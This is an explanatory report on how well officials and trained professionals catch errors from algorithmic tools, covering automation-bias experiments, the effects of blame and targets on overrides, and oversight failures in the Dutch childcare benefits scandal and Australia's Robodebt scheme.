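The fall in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance. An extra calculation from the published figures puts the true effect anywhere from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The increase in correct answers rejected was statistically significant. The group averages give a d′ of about 0.7 without the lesson and 0.4 with it. The experiment is too small to show that the lesson made pupils worse at judging answers, but there is no sign that it made them better.

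When pupils in the two groups rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they found the right one in only 22 of 69 cases, which is not much better than guessing. A caseworker who suspects that a benefit calculation is wrong has the same problem if she can't work out the correct amount, although she can usually ask somebody.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment in which a brief warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. Such a warning teaches people when to be careful, so it is closer to training on a tool's known errors than to general AI literacy. The Estonian text may not have taught pupils when to be careful. Those who read it felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations.

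Simply telling people to be sceptical seems to do little. In two image-classification experiments, the psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau told some participants to question every piece of AI advice. According to TRR 318, the German research centre where they ran the project, the instruction hardly changed how people used the advice, and performance tended to get worse. Participants noticed on their own when the AI began to make more mistakes and trusted it less, and their trust did not fully recover when the AI improved again.

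Knowing more about AI may make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people who used ChatGPT for a task generally overestimated how well they had done, and that those who knew more about AI overestimated by more than novices did. This finding compares different people, so it does not show that AI training causes overconfidence.

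### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The best-known test of longer courses is a randomised trial in medicine, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It took place in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with a ChatGPT recommendation available for each. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. The doctors were free to ignore the recommendations, but about 70 per cent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

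Doctors who got only sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got flawed advice on three of the six cases averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If those averages cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three where both got sound advice, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the three with flawed advice.

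Even after twenty hours of training, these doctors were not immune to bad advice. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or more.

The 14 points are also hard to interpret as a measure of automation bias. The doctors in the flawed group received three wrong recommendations and also missed out on three correct ones. A doctor who spotted all three errors and worked those cases out alone could still have scored lower than a colleague with good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, those who could use a language model scored 71.4 per cent and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 per cent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If good advice raised scores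 as much in the later trial, losing it in half of the cases would lower the average by almost 14 points, even if no doctor deferred to wrong advice. The cases may have differed in difficulty, so this isn't an estimate of what happened, but it shows that the later trial needed a third group, with no advice, to separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

In the earlier trial, the language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it. Like the Los Angeles benefits caseworkers with the best chatbots, these doctors seem to have rejected or overlooked much correct advice. Their training did not prevent this either, though again there was no untrained group for comparison.

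Medical students had similar difficulty judging their own use of AI. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a practice case before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy improved overall, with 65 students doing better, 26 doing worse and 94 staying the same. Students who improved and students who got worse both reported more influence from the AI than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had made their answers more accurate.

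*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 research review, had already concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The medical results fit that conclusion. But training could still reduce the number of errors people accept, and an agency needs to know whether it does before paying for a course.

### Where a warning sends people

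A warning about errors can at least change how much people check. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, nine in ten of them full-time students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated every applicant. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise.

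Everybody read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read how the software produced its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check the information before deciding. Another group read instead that they were responsible for the decision under data protection law and would have to answer questions about their reasons.

In the first task, people who had read about errors opened an average of 15 pages of detail about applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the control group. The reminder about responsibility made no significant difference to how much people checked.

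The extra checking did not lead to better choices. The warned group picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. Neither difference was significant. The control group was already choosing well, so there was little room to improve. Some of the extra effort also went into checking the wrong source. Participants could discover the dashboard's errors only in the applicants' profiles, but in the second task the warned group's only significant increases were in its use of the chat transcripts.

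The evidence that the warning increased checking is modest. Kupfer and colleagues made 18 comparisons with the control group, using nine measures of checking in each task, and only four showed a significant difference. Across the whole sample, people who looked at more of the profile pages tended to choose better applicants. Checking may have improved their choices, or careful people may both check more and choose better.

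The warned group rated its own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. This was partly justified, because two of the four questions behind the score asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings unchecked. But staff surveyed after such a briefing would report that their decisions had improved, even though their choices were no better.

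### Practising on failures

Error-catching improved most clearly in an experiment where the tool failed during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports on 23 engineering students who learned to supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults without the aid. In a second session they practised with it, and the researchers told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check the system.

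About half of the students practised with an aid that missed two faults out of ten, and the experimenters told these students how many faults they had detected. The others practised with an aid that worked perfectly. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and later gave one wrong diagnosis.

| | Warned only | Warned and practised with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
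| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups had only about a dozen people each, so 18 per cent is two students. Even so, the difference at the first missed alarm was unlikely to be due to chance. A warning alone did not prepare most students for an error that the others had learned to look for.

Practice with missed alarms did not help students recognise a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe a similar earlier experiment with the opposite result. Trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that the aid could fail, but they did not check the system more when the aid gave no alarm. People seem to have learned to distrust the function that had failed, rather than to check everything the aid did. For a public agency, this suggests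 that practice on summaries with false statements would not teach caseworkers to look for missing pages. They would also need practice on summaries with omissions.

The second row of the table shows how quickly people can learn from a failure on the job. After one missed alarm in the test, the students who had only been warned did nearly as well as the others. But a missed fault in the simulator soon pushed the air supply outside its safe range. Caseworkers seldom get such a signal when a summary omits something, so practice with known answers should matter more for them than for the students.

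Checking the information didn't always prevent mistakes, either. Among the students who followed the wrong diagnosis, one in five had opened all the information they needed to prove it wrong, but either missed what it meant or discounted it.

Seeing a realistic mix of good and bad output during training may also matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites earlier research in which people accepted more errors from automation that had been consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. A demonstration in which the software gets every example right could therefore prepare staff poorly for catching its errors.

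A two-hour workshop in a French school combined general lessons with practice, and had better results than the Estonian text. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended it with 40 who did not. In the workshop, pupils learned why language models make mistakes, then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

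| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

The workshop pupils rejected more of the bad prompts without rejecting significantly more of the good ones. When judging the chatbot's answers, they also distinguished more sharply between answers to complete and incomplete prompts. This looks more like skill than general suspicion. They got modestly better marks on the problems too.

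The comparison was not randomised, since whole classes took part according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop were absent for the test. If the absentees were weaker pupils, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The workshop was also much longer than the Estonian lesson, so the practice may not explain the difference. Pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI, and about how they monitor their own thinking, did not reliably predict what they did with the chatbot, which is useful to know when evaluating courses.

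### Training that sells the tool

Some training aims to get staff to use a tool more. In their 2022 working paper on the customer-service experiment, Snyder and colleagues tested several ways of teaching participants about the algorithm. The lessons increased reliance, and abstract descriptions of the algorithm's benefits increased it most. Greater reliance made sense for participants who were making little use of a helpful algorithm.

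Such a description would not help anyone recognise a wrong recommendation. As with the Los Angeles chatbots, caseworkers who can't tell right advice from wrong would accept more of both. With a good tool their decisions would probably improve, but they would be less of a check on it, even though the agency may be telling the public that people check the tool's recommendations. A supplier or an enthusiastic manager could easily design a course that has this effect without intending it.

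Explaining how a tool works might also increase reliance on it. One Allegheny screener said she would probably pay more attention to the score if she knew more about where it came from. That would be an improvement only if the explanation also helped her see when the score was wrong.

### Cadets and caseworkers

*What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. All cadets learn about AI, how to work with it, and how to make decisions with serious consequences. They accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, which may be a more encouraging sign for training.

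Selection could explain the difference just as well. West Point chooses its students, and the cadets expect to use military technology in their careers, so they had more reason to take a target identification task seriously. They also volunteered, with 45 per cent of those invited completing the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The public took an earlier survey, when people had less experience of AI. The paper acknowledges that it cannot definitively prove that training made the difference. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would address some of these problems, and randomly assigning people to a course would address more.

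*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) observes that most research on how people work with AI consists of isolated experiments in laboratories or on crowdsourcing platforms. None of the experiments described here compared trained and untrained public servants on the same cases. Caseworkers might gain more from training than students do, because they know the rules and can recognise an odd result, but they might gain less if their workload leaves no time for checking. The people whom Kupfer and colleagues warned about errors opened almost twice as many pages of detail in the first task, and a caseworker with 60 files a day may not have time to do that.

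When an agency next introduces a tool, it could test fairly cheaply whether training helps caseworkers catch errors. It could train a randomly chosen half of them first, then give everyone the same old files, some with wrong recommendations. It would need to count both the wrong recommendations people caught and the right ones they rejected. Repeating the test six months later would show whether the effect lasts. The experiments with pupils and students can't show this because they tested people within days of the lesson.

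## How do blame, targets and paperwork affect overrides?

A caseworker may have the training to recognise a wrong recommendation and the time to check it, but still follow it because she is afraid of being blamed if she overrides it and turns out to be wrong. Suppose a tool recommends stopping a benefit payment, but she thinks the claim is probably sound. If she stops the payment and the claimant was entitled to it, she can say that she followed the software's advice. If she keeps paying and the claim was false, her manager will ask why she thought she knew better. The second mistake is worse for her, even if both do the public equal harm.

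### Being wrong alone

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their main example is a judge who decides whether to jail or release a defendant before trial, with a tool that recommends one or the other. The model assigns a loss of c₁ to jailing someone who would have behaved, and a loss of c₂ to releasing someone who then commits an offence or fails to appear. The judge cares about both losses as much as the public does, but she also bears a personal loss, Δ, if she goes against the tool and turns out to be wrong.

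| The judge's mistake | Tool recommended jail | Tool recommended release |
|---|---|---|
| Jails someone who would have behaved | c₁ | c₁ + Δ₁ |
| Releases someone who offends or fails to appear | c₂ + Δ₂ | c₂ |

Without the personal cost, she should release a defendant if the chance of trouble is no higher than

c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

With the personal cost, and a recommendation to jail, the threshold falls to

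c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂)

If c₁ is 1, c₂ is 4 and Δ₂ is 5 (invented numbers), the threshold falls from 20 to 10 per cent. Suppose the tool recommends jailing 100 defendants and the judge correctly puts each one's risk at 15 per cent. Jailing them all means 85 needless detentions, a loss of 85. Releasing them all means 15 bad releases, a loss of 60 for the public but 135 for the judge, because each one counts as 9 for her instead of 4. She therefore jails them, although the public would be better off if she released them.

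Her estimate of 15 per cent already takes the recommendation into account, so she has not misjudged the evidence. A course on spotting the tool's errors would not help her, just as it would not help the Polish clerks who knowingly accepted wrong profiles.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that the judge follows the tool more often as Δ grows, until she departs from it only when she is certain. The effect is largest in difficult cases, where either choice might be wrong. Her own knowledge of the case then has less influence on the decision, and in some settings the public would do better if the tool gave her no recommendation. One remedy they propose is to withhold the recommendation in cases where the tool's prediction is least certain.

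The extra penalty might come from audits or public criticism, which an agency can address. It might also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, if the judge treats the recommendation as her starting point. The paper is theoretical and does not measure either. Its conclusion that extra deference always does harm depends on the judge weighing the evidence correctly, which many officials don't.

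### Cover for judges

Real bail decisions suggest that a recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied judges in Kentucky, who already saw a risk score for each defendant. From March 2011 the score ran from 0 to 24, and 14 or more counted as high risk, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In June 2011 judges also began to receive recommendations for leniency, but only when the score was below a cut-off.

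The recommendation was based on a score that judges could already see, so any change in their decisions came from the recommendation itself, not from new information about the defendant. Anything else that changed that June should have affected cases on both sides of the cut-off. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. For example, if judges would have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases without the recommendation, they would be lenient in 65 to 70 with it.

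Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. An earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* called this "reputational cover" for visible errors, such as releasing a defendant whom the police then arrest for a violent offence. In the formula above, cover lowers the weight a judge gives to a bad release. If that weight falls from 4 to 2, her threshold rises from 20 to 33 per cent. The results fit this explanation, but judges may also have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted.

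Protection from blame may have improved some decisions. Judges have a reason to be too cautious, because a bad release can make the news, while nobody finds out that a jailed defendant would have come back to court. A recommendation to release counters that caution.

Fear of blame can reduce overrides when a tool recommends detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards their release decisions returned to normal. The rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so there is no sign that public scrutiny made the judges better at using the tool. Judges may become harsher before an election whatever the tool recommends, but the quick return to normal makes it unlikely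 that they had learned something new about risk.

### More effort for the wrong people

A prediction can change an official's behaviour even if it comes with no recommendation. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, the public employment service gave caseworkers predictions of how long newly unemployed people would take to find a job. It wanted them to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment and put more effort into helping them. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, report an experiment with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. It worked as follows:

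1. At or after the first meeting, the caseworker filled in a form about the jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence and job search.
2. She recorded her own estimate of how many days the person would need to find work.
3. The software combined her answers with administrative records and made its own prediction.
4. It showed her the prediction for a randomly chosen half of her jobseekers.
5. The researchers used administrative records to compare how she treated the two halves and what happened to them.

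Each caseworker had jobseekers in both halves, so the comparison does not depend on some caseworkers being more diligent than others.

When the software predicted 90 days or less, showing the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about 6 percentage points. Showing it made no clear difference for people with longer predictions, including those above 180 days, whom the service most wanted to help. Official guidelines recommended the opposite pattern, with a meeting at least every two months for the most employable people and one or two a month for most others.

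The extra attention seems to have worked. Among people with short predictions, those whose caseworker saw the prediction were about 7 percentage points more likely to leave unemployment for a job within three months. By twelve months, the estimates no longer show a clear difference between the effect on these people and on others. Arni and Körtner found no sign that the faster exits led to lower earnings or more returns to unemployment.

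The predictions were very poor, explaining less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3 per cent for the caseworkers' own estimates. Among jobseekers whose prediction stayed hidden, those predicted to be unemployed only briefly were no more likely to find work within three months than those with middling predictions. The extra meetings therefore went to people whom the software had labelled as easy cases but who were not much easier. If caseworkers responded in the same way to an accurate tool, the extra help would go to the people who needed it least.

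### When a prediction becomes a benchmark

Arni and Körtner's explanation is that supervisors could judge caseworkers against the prediction. The Swiss authorities rated employment offices on an index, half of which depended on how many days people drew benefits. About 23 per cent of caseworkers had written targets linked to the index, and supervisors discussed the figures with another 57 per cent without setting formal targets. Before the tool, a caseworker could attribute a slow case to the jobseeker's circumstances. That is harder when the file contains a prediction of 60 days and the person has been out of work for 120.

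In the model, the supervisor expects a case to end within κp days, where p is the prediction and κ is a number that reflects how much leeway the supervisor allows. The caseworker expects the case to take b days if she makes no extra effort, and her effort can shorten it by some fraction between 0 and 1. To avoid blame, she needs

effort = 1 − κp ÷ b

If the result is negative, she needs no extra effort. An invented example, with κ set at 1, shows how the same caseworker would treat different people:

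| Days she expects | Days the software predicts | Effort needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 150 | none |
| 250 | 80 | 0.68 |

The long prediction in the second row removes the pressure, although such predictions were supposed to prompt more help. In the third row, the benchmark is probably out of reach. Arni and Körtner deal with such cases in a second version of the model, in which chance also affects how long a case takes. Extra effort then protects the caseworker most when she expects to finish close to the benchmark, and she has little reason to try when she will probably miss it anyway. The model therefore predicts the largest increase in effort when the software predicts a short case and the caseworker expects one too.

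The next table shows an extra calculation from their published estimates. It gives the percentage-point change in the chance of an early second meeting when the caseworker saw the prediction.

| | Caseworker expected up to 90 days | 91–180 days | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software predicted up to 90 days | +12.9 | 0.0 | +5.9 |
| 91–180 days | +5.5 | −7.0 | −2.2 |
| Over 180 days | −3.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

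The largest increase is where the model predicts it, but the rest of the table fits less well. When the tool's prediction is short, the effect should shrink as the caseworker's own estimate gets longer, yet it is zero in the middle column and positive in the last. The estimates for single cells are imprecise, so these differences may be due to chance. The model also does not obviously explain the fall of 7 points when the tool and the caseworker both expected a middling case.

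Another possible explanation is cream-skimming, in which officials concentrate on easy cases because these improve their results most. If caseworkers were doing this, then even when they saw no prediction they should have favoured people they expected to find work quickly. But Arni and Körtner found that, in the half without predictions, caseworkers' own estimates had no clear connection with how soon they held a second meeting.

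This is good evidence against simple cream-skimming, but it doesn't rule out every version. A caseworker might prefer easy cases but trust her own judgement only when the software agrees. The benchmark explanation assumes that supervisors saw the predictions and used them to judge caseworkers, which the experiment did not measure. An agency could test this by randomly varying whether supervisors can see the prediction.

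If the explanation is right, Kentucky's judges and Fribourg's caseworkers were both protecting themselves. The judges could point to a recommendation if a release went wrong. The caseworkers lost an excuse, so they worked harder on the cases that would look worst if they went slowly. An override rate would not have detected the change in the caseworkers' behavior, because their tool made no recommendation to override.

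### When only disagreement needs a reason

Paperwork can make overriding a tool more work for officials, even if nobody blames them for it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies fixed rules to migrants' records and recommends the next action for staff to consider. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool under freedom of information law. In *Automating the hostile environment*, it reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

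The group argues that this design, combined with demanding targets and backlogs, encourages officials to rubber-stamp recommendations. Suppose an official needs five minutes to consider a recommendation and another six to explain a rejection. If she rejects ten in a day, she spends an hour on explanations. She could have considered 12 more cases in that time, so a manager who counts only completed cases will think she is slow.

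The Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024), which ruled on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, includes the department's account of the tool. The department said that IPIC only makes recommendations and that a person reviews them. It said it encouraged staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and had no targets for how many they accepted or rejected. Accepting a recommendation does not put it into effect, because an official still has to enter the action in the main casework system.

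The Commissioner accepted this explanation and let the department keep the remaining passages secret. The ruling was about releasing information, and the Commissioner did not test whether officials catch the tool's errors.

Parts of the reply weaken the criticism. The second entry gives officials another chance to notice a mistake, and accepting a recommendation now also involves some work. But the department's statement about targets doesn't answer the whole objection. An agency with no target for acceptances can still press staff to get through more cases, which favours whichever answer is quicker. Encouraging staff to reject bad recommendations also doesn't remove the extra work of rejecting them.

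Neither the campaign group's article nor the ruling gives figures for how often officials reject IPIC's recommendations or how often they should. Those figures would be better evidence than the design of the form. In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO that the Home Office's use of IPIC and a second tool broke privacy law, according to Computer Weekly.

### The case for asking for reasons

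An agency can have good grounds for making officials explain their overrides in writing. A person affected by the decision may want to challenge it, and a supervisor can check the reason. Written reasons can also show which overrides work, as they did in Sweden, where the best overrides were based on facts the caseworker could check.

Such a rule may also deter careless overrides, which seem to be common. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. If officials override this badly, the public benefits from fewer overrides.

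The benefit depends on which overrides the rule prevents. An official who knows that a jobseeker starts work on Monday can write that down in a few seconds, while one with only a vague feeling about the person may struggle to justify an override. A rule that mainly discourages the second official will improve decisions. In the following invented example, a caseworker is inclined to override 20 recommendations.

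| Her grounds for overriding | No reason needed | Reason needed | Reason needed, heavy workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact she can cite (8 cases, all correct) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| A sound impression that is hard to put in writing (4 cases, all correct) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A mistaken hunch (8 cases, all wrong) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Net errors removed | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The rule doubles the benefit of her overrides if she has time to write the reasons, even though she makes four fewer good ones. The benefit disappears if she is so busy that she also skips half of the well-founded overrides.

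If caseworkers have to give written reasons only for overrides, a supervisor has no explanation to examine when a caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation. Unless the agency also reviews some acceptances, it will learn a great deal about under-reliance on the tool but almost nothing about over-reliance.

Officials sometimes override a tool even when they have to write a reason. Swedish caseworkers did so thousands of times. The hurried Polish clerks almost never did, but the two systems differed in many other ways.

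## What went wrong in benefit scandals where people could have checked?

Officials had different chances to catch errors in three benefit scandals. In the Netherlands, reviewers examined benefit applications that a risk model had selected. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government raised debts from averaged tax data, mostly without an official looking at the case. In Michigan, the MiDAS system accused unemployed people of fraud, sometimes without staff involvement. Better checking would have prevented some of the harm, but many errors came from rules that staff had to apply, so even a perfectly careful caseworker would have made them.

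### The Dutch reviewers and the hidden reason

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency ran a risk model every month before paying out childcare and rent benefits. The agency trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and daycare, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. In principle, staff reviewed every application that scored above 0.8 and the highest-scoring applications below that.

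The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated the model's use for childcare benefit and reported that reviewers could not see which indicators had raised the score. They could still look at the data, phone the applicant or ask for documents, but it was harder to know what to check. If a reviewer had known that the distance to the daycare centre had raised the score, one phone call might have settled the matter. Many parents who asked what was wrong or missing got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

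One indicator was nationality, and applicants who were not Dutch got a higher score. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Reviewers could not have corrected the discrimination by judging each file well. Suppose that one application in five contains an error, whatever the applicant's nationality, and that the model selects 300 applications from foreigners and 100 from Dutch citizens. Perfect reviewers would correct 60 applications from foreigners and 20 from Dutch citizens. Every correction would be right, but foreigners would face three times as many because the model had selected more of their applications. A reviewer who sees one file at a time has little chance of noticing this.

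People also made discriminatory selections without the model. Amnesty describes how a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

### What the Dutch reviewers did with the files

The benefits agency later examined how reviewers had treated the people the model selected. Staff who had not worked on such cases before went through 2,400 files for *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected half of the files, and the agency had selected the rest in other ways. Two outside professors checked the design and the results.

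The study found no sign that reviewers were harsher when the model had selected the file. Reviewers phoned the applicant or a third party, such as a daycare centre, in 140 of the 1,200 files selected by the model and 83 of the 1,200 comparison files. This is some evidence that a high score did not make them assume the worst. But the comparison group for childcare benefit was people who received large amounts, whom the agency also considered high-risk, and the group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The study therefore shows that reviewers treated one high-risk group much like another. It did not reassess whether any of the decisions were right.

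It also found a failure unrelated to the model. Before stopping a benefit over missing information, the agency legally had to send a letter asking for it and then a reminder. The sample included 100 childcare cases in which the model had selected the application and the benefit was then stopped. Staff had written to 92 of these applicants, and 88 had not replied in full. Only 6 of the 88 got a reminder, though reviewers could have sent one without understanding the model's score. Reminders were rare in the comparison group too, and in some procedures the agency stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder, so this looks more like an agency practice than individual carelessness.

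Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected. This figure probably includes many people who had just not answered a letter, so it is weak evidence that the model was good at finding errors. Few people challenged the result, with about 3,700 objections in all. In the childcare sample, 67 of the 600 people selected by the model objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. The agency chose the sample to include fixed numbers of each outcome, so these shares don't apply to everyone, but they suggest that the low number of objections doesn't prove that the decisions were good.

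A reviewer who got the facts right could still do great harm. Amnesty reports that a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution, was enough for the authorities to reclaim the whole benefit. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, they also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without verifying it. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments. Under these rules, a more observant reviewer would have found more missing signatures, and more families would have had to repay the whole benefit.

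According to Amnesty, the agency also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which rewarded staff for reclaiming benefits whether or not the accusation was correct. Amnesty does not show how much this incentive influenced individual reviewers.

The model was only part of the scandal. According to Amnesty, the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected are officially recognized as victims. Correcting the model alone would have left the harsh rules in place for everyone else.

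### How Robodebt removed the check

Before Robodebt, Australian compliance officers did the checking that human oversight is supposed to provide. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with tax data. Each year, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files where the two differed, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. They looked through each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details of each payment.

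The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined what replaced this process, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. The government planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years. At the old rate, these would have taken about 43 years, so the predicted savings depended on keeping officers out of most cases.

The department now asked people to explain the difference online. It deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters, and it told compliance officers to send people to the website. If someone didn't reply, or confirmed the annual figure without realising how the department would use it, the software divided the income evenly across the period that the employer had reported, which was often longer than the person had worked:

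assumed income per fortnight = reported income ÷ fortnights in the period

But the entitlement depended on what the person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then has no work and claims a benefit from January to June. Her income for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. She correctly declares no income while on the benefit, but the software counts her as earning A$500 in each of those 13 fortnights. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, it calculates that the department overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight. It raises a debt of A$2,600 and may add a 10 per cent penalty, although she owes nothing.

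An officer with her payslips would see the mistake in minutes, but an officer with only the annual figure would find nothing wrong by checking the division. The commission described a manual version of the scheme in 2015, in which staff did the work that the software later took over. Having staff in the process did not help, because they too had to rely on the tax data to raise a debt if the person did not respond.

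Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots. At that rate, if the department wrote to 1,000 people, it would average the income of the 600 who did not respond, however well an officer dealt with the other 400. Some people did not respond because they had moved house or no longer checked their online account. The department could not tell from their silence what they had earned, but it treated that silence as grounds for using the average.

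### Training, targets and warnings

People could ask for a review of a debt, but the officers who did the reviews were poorly prepared. Luke Baker, a review officer from 2014 to 2017, told the commission that staff had not been trained to review decisions made by averaging. Before Robodebt, the debt team had usually supplied something to explain a debt, but under the scheme this was missing, according to *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. Baker called the basis for the debts "bizarre or magical". The department's former chief counsel listed the extent of staff training among the scheme's "massive failures", The New Daily (2023) reported.

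Judging by Baker's evidence, training could have taught him how averaging worked and why it was unreliable, but he would still have had to get the missing records from the person or the employer, sometimes for work done five years earlier.

Targets made it harder for staff to slow down. One former worker described a "total obsession with getting numbers", and said managers told staff whether they were meeting their targets but not what the targets were. Some senior staff also resisted an overhaul of Robodebt, according to The New Daily's *Top staff 'resistant' to Robodebt overhaul* (2022). Karen Harfield, the department's general manager for customer compliance, said she knew by about September 2016 that averaging was affecting more people than the department had intended.

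Some frontline staff noticed a more basic problem. In January 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed the head of the department to say that she was being "misled" about averaging and that the government was raising debts that did not exist. The Canberra Times reports that nobody acted on the warning and that Taylor resigned that July. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who had reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing. It also notes that other public servants told the commission anonymously that they had felt silenced.

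SBS reported that a later inquiry into officials' conduct found that intimidating senior leaders had created a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks. Some leaders had also passed unsustainable amounts of work to junior staff. We can't tell from these accounts how many officers recognised the flaw, since people who had objected were probably more likely to give evidence. But Taylor's case shows that some of the department's staff could detect the error. The error continued because the people who could change the method did not act on what she told them.

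The Royal Commission recommended that the agency consult frontline staff properly when it designs new programmes, and that managers review and respond to their feedback. This would have given Taylor a better way to raise her concerns than emailing the head of the department, but it only works if managers want to hear about problems.

The scheme's most basic fault was legal, and frontline staff had little chance of discovering it. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled Social Services colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet submission.

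It found that a second official had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, in a 2017 investigation. The department had paused the system that January. In April the Ombudsman concluded that it was operating in line with the law, and the department restarted it. The system continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The Ombudsman, an outside investigator with far more power than a compliance officer, had failed to stop the scheme, at least partly because officials had provided misleading information.

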